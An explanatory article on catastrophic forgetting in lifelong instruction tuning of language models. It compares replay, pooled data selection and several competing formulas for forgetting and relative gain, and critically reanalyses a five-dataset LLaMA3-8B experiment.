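# Lifelong instruction tuning of language models: how much is forgotten, and how much data selection helps

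## What is lifelong instruction tuning?

Lifelong instruction tuning means training a language model on new collections of instructions and responses as they come out, while trying to keep the abilities it gained from earlier ones. *Adapt-∞* (Maharana, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a setting in which each new dataset joins a growing pool and the developer chooses what to train on at each step. It is part of continual learning, an older branch of machine learning that studies how a model can learn from data arriving in sequence.

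### Instructions, responses and the loss

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. They do this by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is poor at following requests. Developers then apply instruction tuning, a much shorter stage of training. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which each example pairs an instruction with the response the model should give.

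Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, give a minimal case. The instruction is "Translate to English: Je t'aime." and the response is "I love you." The model processes both, but the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, depends only on how well it predicts the response. For N examples with instructions x and responses y, and a model with weights θ, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, write the loss as

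$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the response tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, "love" 0.8 and "you" 0.9, ignoring the full stop. The product is 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. The loss doesn't include the probabilities of the tokens in the instruction, "Translate to English". Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

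When training combines datasets with short and long responses, counting every token equally gives a 300-token response a hundred times the weight of a 3-token one. Sutawika and colleagues therefore divided each token's loss by the length of its response, so that a multiple-choice answer counted as much as a long translation.

### Repeated tuning and catastrophic forgetting

Many groups publish instruction datasets at different times, and the datasets teach different things. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) conclude from earlier work, in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, that it is hard to find one dataset, or even one combination, that performs best on every evaluation.

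The differences between datasets can be large. In *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model, separately on a dozen Chinese datasets and tested each resulting model on two benchmarks. Belle-eval has 1,000 varied instructions, and ChatGPT grades the responses. MMCU has multiple-choice exam questions in medicine, law, psychology and education. Tuning on Alpaca-GPT4, 49,000 examples generated with GPT-4, raised BLOOM's Belle-eval score from 48.2 to 58.1. Tuning on the Chinese part of xP3, which draws on conventional language-processing tasks with brief answers, lowered it to 29.4. Yet the two tuned models scored almost the same on MMCU, at 19.1 and 18.8, up from 4.0 before tuning.

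A developer who wants the benefits of several datasets could merge them all and retrain from the base model whenever a new dataset appears. Each addition increases the compute this takes, and Chen and colleagues point out that keeping old examples can also raise privacy problems. The developer could instead train the current model on the new data alone, which takes less compute.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. New examples change the same weights that the old abilities depend on, and the loss above does not penalize worse answers to old instructions. Si and colleagues saw such a decline in BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM that Sutawika and colleagues had tuned on xP3. BLOOMZ's initial MMCU score of 30.4 was the highest of the open models they tested. Further tuning on Alpaca-GPT4 lowered that score substantially but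 improved the model's Belle-eval results. BLOOMZ had scored well partly because it answered exam questions with a bare option number, as the test required, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model lost medical or legal knowledge.

In lifelong instruction tuning, learning new tasks conflicts with retaining old ones. If the model adapts freely to the newest dataset, nothing protects what it learned earlier, but freezing its weights to prevent forgetting would also stop it from learning. However, training on a later task sometimes improves performance on an earlier one, an effect called backward transfer.

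### Five datasets in a row

Maharana and colleagues developed Adapt-∞, a method for choosing training data, mainly for models that handle both images and text. In an appendix, they tested it on text alone. They tuned LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on five datasets in turn, using 25,000 examples at each step, and measured how its scores on six standard benchmarks changed.

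The first dataset was Natural Instructions, which Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, built from instructions that researchers had written for paid crowd workers. The second was Alpaca-CoT, by Si and colleagues; "CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning responses with the reasoning written out. The third was xP3, for which BigScience's *Dataset Card for xP3* lists 16 kinds of task. The fourth was UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations that Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. The last was Firefly, a Chinese dataset that YeungNLP (2023) released as *firefly-train-1.1M* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

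| Dataset, in training order | Size | Languages | Tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 193,000 examples in 61 tasks | English | Writing and answering questions, classification, small edits, verification | Crowd-work instructions and data from nine existing datasets |
| Alpaca-CoT | Part used not specified | Several, including Chinese | General requests, chats, exams, written-out reasoning | Many public datasets gathered in one project |
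| xP3 | An English collection, P3, plus 30 multilingual datasets | 46, with English at 39% of the data; also code | 16 kinds, including translation and program writing | Existing datasets fitted with English prompts |
| UltraChat | 1,468,352 dialogues, 3.8 turns on average | English | Questions about the world, writing, work on a supplied text | Two copies of ChatGPT in conversation, one playing the user |
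| Firefly | About 1.1 million examples | Chinese | 23 language-processing tasks, single-turn | Existing datasets recast as instructions |

Maharana and colleagues cite the original Natural Instructions, which can be confused with its much larger successor. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the idea to 1,616 tasks, 5 million examples and 55 languages, with the help of 88 contributors.

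Their training order also differs from their publication order. xP3 dates from 2022, before Alpaca-CoT, and Firefly appeared in April 2023, a month before the UltraChat paper. The training order is an experimental choice, and a different one might produce different losses.

### Single tasks and mixtures

Continual learning research traditionally trains a model on a stream of single tasks. Chen and colleagues formalize this by giving each task t its own training set, input distribution and set of possible labels. A model might learn to classify film reviews, then to summarize news, then to translate. Because each dataset covers one task, a researcher can track one score per task, and a developer who wants to preserve old skills can store a hundred examples from each task.

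A stream of multi-task datasets lacks those clean boundaries, partly because the datasets overlap. Alpaca-CoT, the collection that Si and colleagues assembled, contains both Firefly and the Chinese part of xP3. Depending on which parts of Alpaca-CoT went into the five-dataset experiment, LLaMA3-8B may already have trained at the second step on material that was treated as new at the third and fifth. The collection's copy of Firefly also includes half a million examples from Belle, another dataset in the collection. Such borrowing is common. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes Flan 2022, a widely used English collection, as including both P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions.

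Some tasks also have many more examples than others. Natural Instructions has 53,000 question-answering examples but only 9,000 verification examples. In xP3, some African languages, such as Twi, occur only in translation examples. If no later dataset contains Twi, the model will get no more direct practice in it, whereas it will keep seeing question answering. Wang, Mishra and colleagues limited each task in their enlarged collection to 6,500 examples to reduce this imbalance, but a developer who merges datasets from different sources inherits the proportions their makers chose.

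Datasets in the stream may also be labeled differently. Tasks are named in Natural Instructions, but Ding and colleagues deliberately organized UltraChat around three broad sectors rather than specific tasks. A single conversation can start with a factual question and end with a request to rewrite the answer as a letter. Without a common labeling scheme, a developer must identify the tasks, by hand or with an algorithm, before setting aside an equal number of examples from each. Forgetting also becomes harder to trace, because a skill may drop after one dataset and recover after the next when the two datasets happen to share material.

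### Four ways of training on a stream

In this example, three datasets of 1,000 examples each arrive in the order A, B, C. A contains questions and answers, B contains translations, and C contains chats. The table shows the training data for each run under four methods, assuming a 10% share for replay and a budget of 500 examples per step for pooled selection.

| Method | When A arrives | When B arrives | When C arrives |
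|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential tuning | 1,000 from A | 1,000 from B | 1,000 from C |
| Replay | 1,000 from A | 1,000 from B, 100 from A | 1,000 from C, 100 each from A and B |
| Pooled selection | 500 from A | 500 from A and B together | 500 from A, B and C together |
| Multi-task training | No training yet | No training yet | One run on all 3,000 |

Sequential tuning reuses no earlier data, so the model last trained on A two steps before it trains on chats. Maharana and colleagues treat sequential tuning as a rough lower bound on what any other method should achieve.

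Replay mixes a small share of earlier data into each new round. The stored examples form the replay buffer, which some methods fill with generated examples when the originals are unavailable. Most of the training examples in each round are still new. In the last round of the toy stream, 200 of the 1,200 examples are old, or about 17%.

In pooled selection, the developer merges old and new data at every step and trains the current model on a subset of the whole pool. The simplest version picks the subset at random. Other versions rank examples by an importance score, such as the loss on each one, or try to balance the subset across skills. With random selection, A, B and C would each supply about 167 of the 500 examples in the last step. Two thirds of the training data would be old, compared with a sixth under replay, and the model would see far fewer new examples. The two methods can therefore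 differ in both the proportion of old data and the amount of training, and either difference could contribute to a better score.

Datasets rarely have equal sizes, and a random sample roughly preserves their proportions. Suppose a pool contained all of Natural Instructions and UltraChat and nothing else, with each dialogue counted as one example. A random sample of 25,000 would include about 2,900 examples from Natural Instructions, and only around 135 of those would be verification examples.

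Multi-task training waits until all the data is available and trains the original model on everything in a single run. It serves mainly as a standard of comparison for lifelong methods. Its scores are only a rough upper limit on what those methods can achieve, although researchers often treat them as the limit. Maharana and colleagues note that, after the combined run, the model can do badly on tasks with little data. The survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues describes work in which combining mathematics, coding and general instructions helped when the amount of mixed data was small and hurt when it was large.

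All four methods determine which examples the model trains on, but not which weights training can change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices that modify their effect. When Si and colleagues applied LoRA to a BLOOM model with about 7 billion parameters, they trained 15 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the model has. Maharana and colleagues report using LoRA for their image-and-text model but do not say whether they used it for LLaMA3-8B.

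## How are forgetting rate and relative gain calculated?

Researchers measure forgetting by running the same benchmarks on a model after each training step and condensing the scores into one or two numbers. Relative gain compares the model's scores with reference scores, and forgetting rate measures how far its scores fell over the training sequence. The formula for each varies between studies.

The made-up scores below show how much the choice of formula matters. The model learns both skills at step 1 and then trains on three more datasets.

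| Benchmark | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 36.45 |

### Relative gain against a specialist

Tasks often have different scoring scales, so researchers divide each score by a reference before averaging. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, taught eight new writing tasks, one after another, to T0, a model already tuned on 50 datasets. Their reference, which they call the upper bound, is the score of a model tuned on one task alone. For task n,

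$$\text{relative gain}_n = \frac{s_n}{UB_n}$$

where s_n is the model's current score on the task and UB_n is the upper bound. A value of 1, or 100%, means that the model does as well as the specialist. The value normally lies below 1 until the model has trained on task n. After that, Scialom and colleagues interpret a value below 1 as forgetting. For the tasks T0 had already learned, they used its starting score as the upper bound.

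A model can exceed this upper bound. The larger of their two models had a final score of 65.8 on haiku writing, compared with the specialist's 63.9, for a relative gain of 103%. In a separate experiment, they used "relative gain" to mean the percentage change from a model's initial score. The larger model started at 31.6 on haiku writing, so its gain would be 108% by that definition. If it had learned nothing, its relative gain would be 49% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

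Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, a study of replay, kept the single-task upper bound and averaged the ratio over earlier tasks. At stage i, when the model has just trained on task i,

$$G_i = \frac{100\%}{i-1}\left(\frac{R_1^i}{U_1}+\dots+\frac{R_{i-1}^i}{U_{i-1}}\right)$$

Here G_i is the relative gain, R_j^i is the model's score on an earlier task j after stage i, and U_j is the upper bound for that task. The score is Rouge-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and a reference response, even with other words in between. The sum stops at i−1, so it excludes the newest task.

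A low relative gain can reflect poor learning as well as forgetting. Suppose specialists scored 60 on benchmark A and 50 on B. The model's final scores of 40 and 36.45 would then be 66.7% and 72.9% of the specialists' scores, for a relative gain of 69.8%. But the model's highest score on A was 50, so forgetting accounts for only 10 of the 20 points by which it trails the specialist on that benchmark.

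### Relative gain against sequential tuning

A collection such as UltraChat doesn't correspond to any one benchmark, which leaves no obvious specialist to compare with. In the Adapt-∞ experiments, Maharana and colleagues took their reference scores from sequential tuning instead:

$$r^T = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{P_s^T}{\text{upper bound}_s}\times 100\%$$

S is the number of skills, P_s^T is the score on skill s after the final step T, and the upper bound for s is the best score that sequential tuning reached on that skill at any step. These best scores can come from different steps, so there may be no single model that reached all of them.

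If the example scores came from sequential tuning, the upper bound would be 50 for both benchmarks. Sequential tuning would have a relative gain of 80% on A and 72.9% on B, or about 76.5% overall. Its relative gain could never exceed 100%, because a final score can't be higher than the best score in the same row. Other methods can exceed 100%. One that finished with 55 on A and 50 on B would have a relative gain of 105%. So would one that finished with 60 on A and 45 on B, although its score on B is 10% below the upper bound.

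Maharana and colleagues report a relative gain of 102.3% for Adapt-∞ on their image-and-text model, using 25,000 examples per step. Its final scores were therefore slightly better, on average, than the best scores from sequential tuning, but the model did not necessarily match a specialist in every skill. The figure also depends on how well sequential tuning went. If sequential tuning had been run badly and never scored above 40 on A, every other method's relative gain on A would be a quarter higher. Multi-task training had a relative gain of 92.5%.

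Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, a study of when to replay old data, define a similar ratio with yet another reference. For dataset d,

$$\tilde{s}_d = \frac{s_d}{\max(s_d^{\max},\,\epsilon)}$$

where s_d is the final score, s_d^max is the best score that the same run reached at any stage, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They average this over the datasets. No run can exceed 1, and a method that learns little can still do very well. A model that reached 20 on benchmark A and stayed there would get a perfect 1, whereas its relative gain against sequential tuning would be 40%.

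### Three ways to measure a fall

Maharana and colleagues calculate their forgetting rate from each change between consecutive steps:

$$f = \frac{100\%}{ST}\sum_{s,\,t}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{P_s^t}{P_s^{t-1}}\right)$$

P_s^t is the score on skill s after step t, and P_s^{t−1} is the score one step earlier. The fraction is the share of the earlier score that remains, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share lost. The "max" replaces a rise with zero, and the formula averages the results over all S skills and T steps. The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which gives zero or a negative number, but reports the rates as positive.

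On benchmark A, the score falls by 20%, rises by 25% and falls by 20% again. The rise counts as zero, so the forgetting rate is (20 + 0 + 20) / 3, or 13.3%. On benchmark B, the score falls by 10% at every step, so the rate is 10%. The average of the two rates is 11.7%.

Wang and colleagues ignore everything between the first score and the last. Their forgetting rate for task i is

$$FG_i = \frac{R_i^{*}-R_i^{-1}}{R_i^{*}}\times 100\%$$

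R_i^* is the model's score on task i just after training on it, and R_i^{−1} is its score on that task after the whole sequence. The "−1" marks the last stage and isn't an exponent. The task's forgetting rate is the drop from R_i^* to R_i^{−1}, as a percentage of R_i^*. Benchmark A falls from 50 to 40, a rate of 20%, and B falls from 50 to 36.45, a rate of 27.1%. The rate is negative if the final score is higher than R_i^*.

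Lu and colleagues define average forgetting as the largest later drop from the score just after learning:

$$\mathcal{F}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\max_{t>i}\left[F_i(D_i)-F_t(D_i)\right]$$

In this formula, T is the number of datasets, and F_t(D_i) is the score on dataset i after training on dataset t. The sum leaves out the last dataset because no dataset comes after it. The result is in points rather than percent. The largest drops are 10 points for benchmark A and 13.55 for benchmark B.

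| Measure | A | B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop per step (Maharana and colleagues) | 13.3% | 10% | A |
| Loss by the end (Wang and colleagues) | 20% | 27.1% | B |
| Largest later drop (Lu and colleagues) | 10 points | 13.55 points | B |

The stepwise rate ranks the benchmarks in the opposite order because it does not count A's recovery at step 3. A then loses the same 10 points again, and the formula counts both losses. B falls more gently but never recovers. The stepwise rate is more useful to a developer who releases a new model after every step, since users experience each drop. The loss by the end matters more to a developer who will only use the last model.

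In this example the other two measures agree, but they can differ. If a score goes from 50 to 20 and then recovers to 48, the loss by the end is 4%, the largest later drop is 30 points, and the stepwise rate is 30%.

Ignoring rises also makes random variation look like forgetting. A model that scores 50, 48, 50, 48 and 50 on a benchmark has no net loss, yet its stepwise rate is 2% and the largest-drop measure would give 2 points. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much scores vary when researchers repeat the same test.

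### Counting answers instead of averaging scores

All of these measures start from average scores, and an average can stay flat while many individual answers change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared answers to the same multiple-choice questions before and after a stage of training. They define forgetting (F) as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) as the share that go from wrong to right:

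$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}$$

$$BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

N is the number of questions. The value a_i is 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and "pre" and "post" mean before and after training. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

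The change in accuracy is BT minus F, so it doesn't show how large either one is. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have kept all 60, or it may have lost 20 and gained 20 others. Harmon and colleagues argue that these cases aren't equivalent, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another.

They found a nearly flat average of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. After a correction for guessing, the instruction-tuned version lost 10.8% of answers and gained 11.4% compared with the base model, a net gain of 0.6 points.

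Older work measures backward transfer on whole tasks rather than single answers. Lu and colleagues write the effect of the full sequence on dataset i as F_T(D_i) − F_i(D_i). A negative value indicates forgetting, as on benchmarks A (−10 points) and B (−13.55). Because task-level backward transfer is a single difference, it shows either a gain or a loss, whereas the item-level measures can show both at once.

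### Subtracting lucky guesses

A model may guess an answer correctly before training and incorrectly afterward, which looks like forgetting even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that each answer comes either from knowledge or from a random pick among k options. On a four-option test, three quarters of guesses should be wrong, so there should be one correct guess for every three wrong answers. A model with 80% accuracy gets 20% of questions wrong, so another 6.7% should be correct guesses, which leaves 73.3% answered from knowledge.

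In general, with average accuracy ā, the share of lucky guesses is (1 − ā)/(k − 1). To estimate how often a lucky guess turns into a wrong answer, they multiply that share before training by the error rate after training:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}^{\text{post}})$$

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

The chance term for backward transfer is the error rate before training times the share of lucky guesses after training. This equals the chance term for forgetting, so the correction subtracts the same amount from losses and gains unless one of them reaches zero.

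The paper illustrates the correction with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. It gives raw forgetting as 10% and corrected forgetting as "only about 6%". By its own formula, however, the chance term is (0.20 / 3) × 0.30, or 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. Raw forgetting is 10% only if no wrong answer became right. If 15% of answers went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same amount, but corrected forgetting would be 13%.

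The correction is only approximate. Suppose a model hasn't changed between two tests and scores 80% on four-option questions, which means it guesses on 26.7% of them. If it guesses afresh on the second test, a quarter of its guesses will be right the first time, and three quarters of those correct guesses will be wrong the second time, which is 5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it uses the error rate on the whole test, 20%, instead of the 75% that applies to guesses. The unchanged model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% and gained 3.7%.

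By the same reasoning, if all the questions had four options, fresh guesses could account for up to 4.6 points each of the loss and the gain in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the change in each direction would remain. Other errors lead to underestimates. Some forgotten answers aren't counted because the model guesses them correctly, and if a model always makes the same guess, the formula subtracts chance flips that never happened. Harmon and colleagues state that they assume guesses are random and independent, and they note that a wrong answer after training may mean the model failed to retrieve knowledge rather than lost it.

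They also report a ceiling for forgetting, the estimated share of questions that the model knew before training:

$$F_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{k\,\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

F is a share of all questions, so a model that knew little can't forget much by this measure. In the 80% example, the ceiling is 73.3%, so corrected forgetting of 8% is about 11% of what the model knew. With a ceiling of 16%, the same 8% would be half of what it knew.

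### Comparing two published rates

Column headings aren't always a reliable guide to what a number measures, so a reader first needs its definition. For example, Lu and colleagues compare three replay schedules with accuracies of 84.6%, 87.2% and 89.1%. They list forgetting values of 0.0, 2.6 and 4.5 and mark lower values as better, but each value exactly equals the schedule's accuracy gain over the first schedule. Read literally, the column would mean that the most accurate schedule forgets the most, but in the caption they credit that schedule with the lowest forgetting.

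Percentages can make small changes on a hard benchmark look large. A fall from 10 to 8 and a fall from 50 to 40 are both 20%, but the first is 2 points and the second is 10. When comparing percentages between studies, it also matters whether the loss is relative to the score at the previous step, the score just after learning or the best score so far.

Measured forgetting also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested their model on held-out examples of the tasks it was trained on, while Maharana and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B on six general benchmarks. Poor scores on held-out examples show that the model has lost tasks it was taught. A lower score on a general benchmark may instead reflect a loss of abilities from pretraining, and the benchmark may not cover some of the tuned skills. Even with identical questions, the prompt can change the result. Harmon and colleagues measured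 far more forgetting in models specialized for code when they used a chat-style prompt instead of worked examples.

Finally, the relationship between the stepwise rate and the total loss depends on the number of steps. A steady 10% loss per step compounds to 27.1% after three steps and 65.1% after ten. A single 20% drop followed by stable scores gives a rate of 6.7% over three steps and 2% over ten, although the total loss is 20% in both cases. A sequence of five datasets has four changes to average if testing starts after the first dataset and five if it starts with the untuned model. Maharana and colleagues don't specify which they used for LLaMA3-8B. If the first dataset caused no drops, including it would lower a rate of 20% to 16%.

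## How much did LLaMA3-8B forget across five instruction datasets?

LLaMA3-8B's benchmark scores fell by an average of 18.1% per step when Maharana and colleagues tuned it on five instruction datasets in turn. Training on random samples of old and new data reduced the average drop to 5.6%, and balancing the samples across skills reduced it to 2.3%. They report the experiment in one paragraph and one small table in an appendix. It appears in the version of the paper published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, but not in the October 2024 version.

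### The tests and the results

The datasets were Natural Instructions, Alpaca-CoT, xP3, UltraChat and Firefly, in that order, with 25,000 training examples per step. Maharana and colleagues took their six benchmarks from *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a 2023 study of open instruction datasets:

- **MMLU:** multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects
- **GSM:** grade-school math word problems
- **BBH:** difficult reasoning tasks from a larger collection called BIG-Bench
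- **TydiQA:** questions in several languages, with answers in a passage of text
- **CodexEval:** short programming problems, each with tests that the code must pass
- **AlpacaEval:** open-ended requests, with another language model comparing each response with a reference model's

CodexEval is better known as HumanEval. The other name comes from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, as Ai2's *Camels in a Changing Climate* explains.

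The experiment compared sequential tuning, random selection from the pool, and LITE-Adapt-∞, a version of Adapt-∞ that needs less compute. LITE-Adapt-∞ sorts the pool into skill clusters, draws evenly from them and permanently discards near-duplicates.

| Method | Relative gain | Forgetting rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential tuning | Not given | 18.1% | 36.8 |
| Random selection | 91.6% | 5.6% | 41.8 |
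| LITE-Adapt-∞ | 97.8% | 2.3% | 43.1 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the six scores after the last step. The forgetting rate is the average drop per step. Relative gain is measured against sequential tuning's best scores.

### The loss by the end

Maharana and colleagues calculate the 18.1% as an average over benchmarks and steps, so it is not the total loss. They describe it as "up to 18%", but some drops were probably much larger. If every benchmark had fallen by 18.1% at each of four steps, the model would have finished 55% below its initial scores.

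The actual loss by the end was probably much smaller. The table gives no relative gain for sequential tuning, but the other two rows allow a rough estimate. Dividing random selection's average accuracy by its relative gain gives 41.8 / 0.916, or about 45.6, and the same calculation for LITE-Adapt-∞ gives 44.1. Both numbers approximate the average of sequential tuning's best scores. Sequential tuning finished at 36.8, roughly 16% to 19% lower.

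This is only approximate, because the average of several ratios differs from the ratio of two averages. The paper does report a relative gain for sequential tuning in its image-and-text results, so the method can be checked there. The same calculation from the random-selection row gives 65%, and the reported figure is 68%.

If the estimate for LLaMA3-8B is about right, scores must have risen as well as fallen, because repeated drops averaging 18.1% would otherwise have left a much bigger gap. Most likely, some benchmarks fell after one dataset and recovered after another, as happened in the image-and-text experiment.

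The final scores also depend on which dataset came last. Firefly is in Chinese, and none of the six benchmarks, not even the multilingual TydiQA, tests Chinese. Sequential tuning therefore ended with training that does little to raise the scores. The selection methods drew part of their last training set from the earlier datasets. If the pool had contained only Natural Instructions, UltraChat and Firefly, for example, a random sample of 25,000 would have included about 10,000 Firefly examples. Some of random selection's advantage in accuracy may come from training less on Firefly, which may also have left the model worse at Chinese, a loss the benchmarks don't measure. With UltraChat last, sequential tuning might have scored higher, at least on AlpacaEval.

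### What random selection contributes

Most of the improvement comes from random selection. Compared with sequential tuning, LITE-Adapt-∞ lowers the forgetting rate by 15.8 points and raises accuracy by 6.3 points. Random selection alone lowers forgetting by 12.5 points and raises accuracy by 5.0, about 79% of each improvement, and needs no extra computation to score or sort the examples.

Balancing the sample across skills reduces forgetting by the remaining 3.3 points and raises accuracy by the remaining 1.3 points. The reduction in forgetting is more than half of what is left after random selection. The accuracy gain is small enough that a single benchmark could explain it. A gain of 1.3 points in the average of six benchmarks is 7.8 points in total, and solving 13 more of CodexEval's 164 problems would be enough to produce it.

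LITE-Adapt-∞'s advantage is larger in relative gain than in accuracy. If every benchmark had improved by the same percentage, the extra 1.3 points of accuracy would have raised relative gain from 91.6% to about 94%, but it rose to 97.8%. LITE-Adapt-∞ must have done comparatively well on benchmarks where sequential tuning's best score was low, because each point of accuracy adds more to relative gain there.

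### The missing scores for the untuned model

The table doesn't include LLaMA3-8B's scores from before any of this tuning. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2 8B* gives scores on the same benchmarks for the untuned model and for a version that Ai2 tuned once on a mixture of instruction data. The tuned version is roughly a multi-task baseline, though it was trained on different datasets.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Tuned once on a mixture |
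|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.9 | 60.6 |
| GSM | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| BBH | 65.3 | 59.2 |
| TydiQA | 66.8 | 56.2 |
| CodexEval | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval | Not given | 79.4 |
| Average without AlpacaEval | 64.0 | 61.1 |

These scores are far above those in the five-dataset experiment. There, the LITE-Adapt-∞ model averaged at most 51.7 on the five benchmarks other than AlpacaEval, about 12 points below the untuned model, and it averaged less if it scored above zero on AlpacaEval. If the test conditions were the same, all three methods left the model worse on those five benchmarks than it was before tuning.

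The test conditions may well have differed. Ai2 gave the model ten attempts at each programming problem and showed it worked examples before the math questions, whereas Maharana and colleagues don't specify their settings. Several stricter tests together could explain the gap, but a stricter programming test alone couldn't, because the CodexEval score would have to drop from 66.4 to about 5.

The relative gain of 97.8% is measured against the best that sequential tuning achieved, an average of perhaps 44 to 46 points. If the untuned model would have scored well above that on the same tests, LITE-Adapt-∞ nearly matched a model that had already lost a lot of ability. The forgetting rate would also miss that loss if it starts from the scores after the first dataset. Testing LLaMA3-8B once before training would have shown whether there was such a loss.

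The model card also shows how much one benchmark can change an average. After the first round of tuning, Ai2 trained the model further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Its TydiQA score fell from 56.2 to 21.2, while its MMLU score stayed almost the same, at 60.9. A 35-point fall on one of six benchmarks lowers the average by 5.8 points, nearly the whole 6.3-point difference between sequential tuning and LITE-Adapt-∞. Maharana and colleagues give no scores for individual benchmarks or steps, so sequential tuning may have damaged many abilities a little or one severely.

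### Other gaps in the comparison

It isn't clear how much data sequential tuning used. According to the appendix, the model trained on 25,000 examples per step, "similar to" the image-and-text experiments. But in those experiments, sequential tuning used each dataset in full, and only the selection methods were limited to 25,000. If the same was true for text, sequential tuning trained on about 59 times as many examples as the other methods at the UltraChat step and 44 times as many at the Firefly step. In that case, part of the 12.5-point reduction in forgetting could come from training on less data rather than from training on old data again.

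A sequential run with 25,000 examples from each new dataset would distinguish between the two explanations. The comparison between random selection and LITE-Adapt-∞ doesn't have this problem, because both used 25,000 examples.

The text experiment also has no plain replay baseline, so its results can't show whether pooled selection does better than a small replay buffer for LLaMA3-8B. In the image-and-text experiment, which has one, adding 10% of past datasets to each round cut the forgetting rate from 26.0% to 6.6%. Without a multi-task baseline, the text results also can't show how close the selection methods come to the benefit of training on all the datasets at once.

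All the results come from one model and one order of datasets, and Maharana and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Random selection could draw a different sample each time, so its scores would vary between runs. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give some idea of the likely variation. They trained a model of about 8 billion parameters on general instructions, math, code, reasoning and safety in turn, choosing examples only from the current stage's data. With random selection, scores fell an average of 4.8 points from their earlier best, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over three runs. Scores on the current stage had a standard deviation of 0.7.

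If LLaMA3-8B's results varied by similar amounts, chance couldn't explain the 12.5-point difference in forgetting between sequential tuning and random selection. The further 3.3 points from balancing would probably also be real. The 1.3-point difference in accuracy would be much less certain.

The choice of model and datasets may matter more than random variation. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) tested four language models on sequences of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and found that forgetting occurred consistently, but its size varied considerably with the type of task, the stage of training and the model. Those sequences consist of single tasks rather than whole collections, but the results are a reason not to expect the same 18.1% from another model or another training order.

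The appendix also omits details needed to repeat the experiment, including the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the size of the pool after LITE-Adapt-∞ discards near-duplicates. It doesn't specify which importance scores the method used on text, where an image-based score can't apply. Maharana and colleagues have released code for the paper, which may answer some of these questions.

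### A similar sequence with scores at every stage

A limited search found no replication of the five-dataset experiment. The most detailed recent comparison is *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model in four stages and tested it after each one. The stages were math, web-style search for facts, customer service for online shops, and instruction following. The comparison is loose because each stage taught one kind of ability and most of the training was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs instead of supplying a response to imitate.

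| Test | Untuned | After math | After search | After e-commerce | After instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (competition math) | 6.5 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| NQ (factual questions) | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| τ³-Retail (customer service) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |

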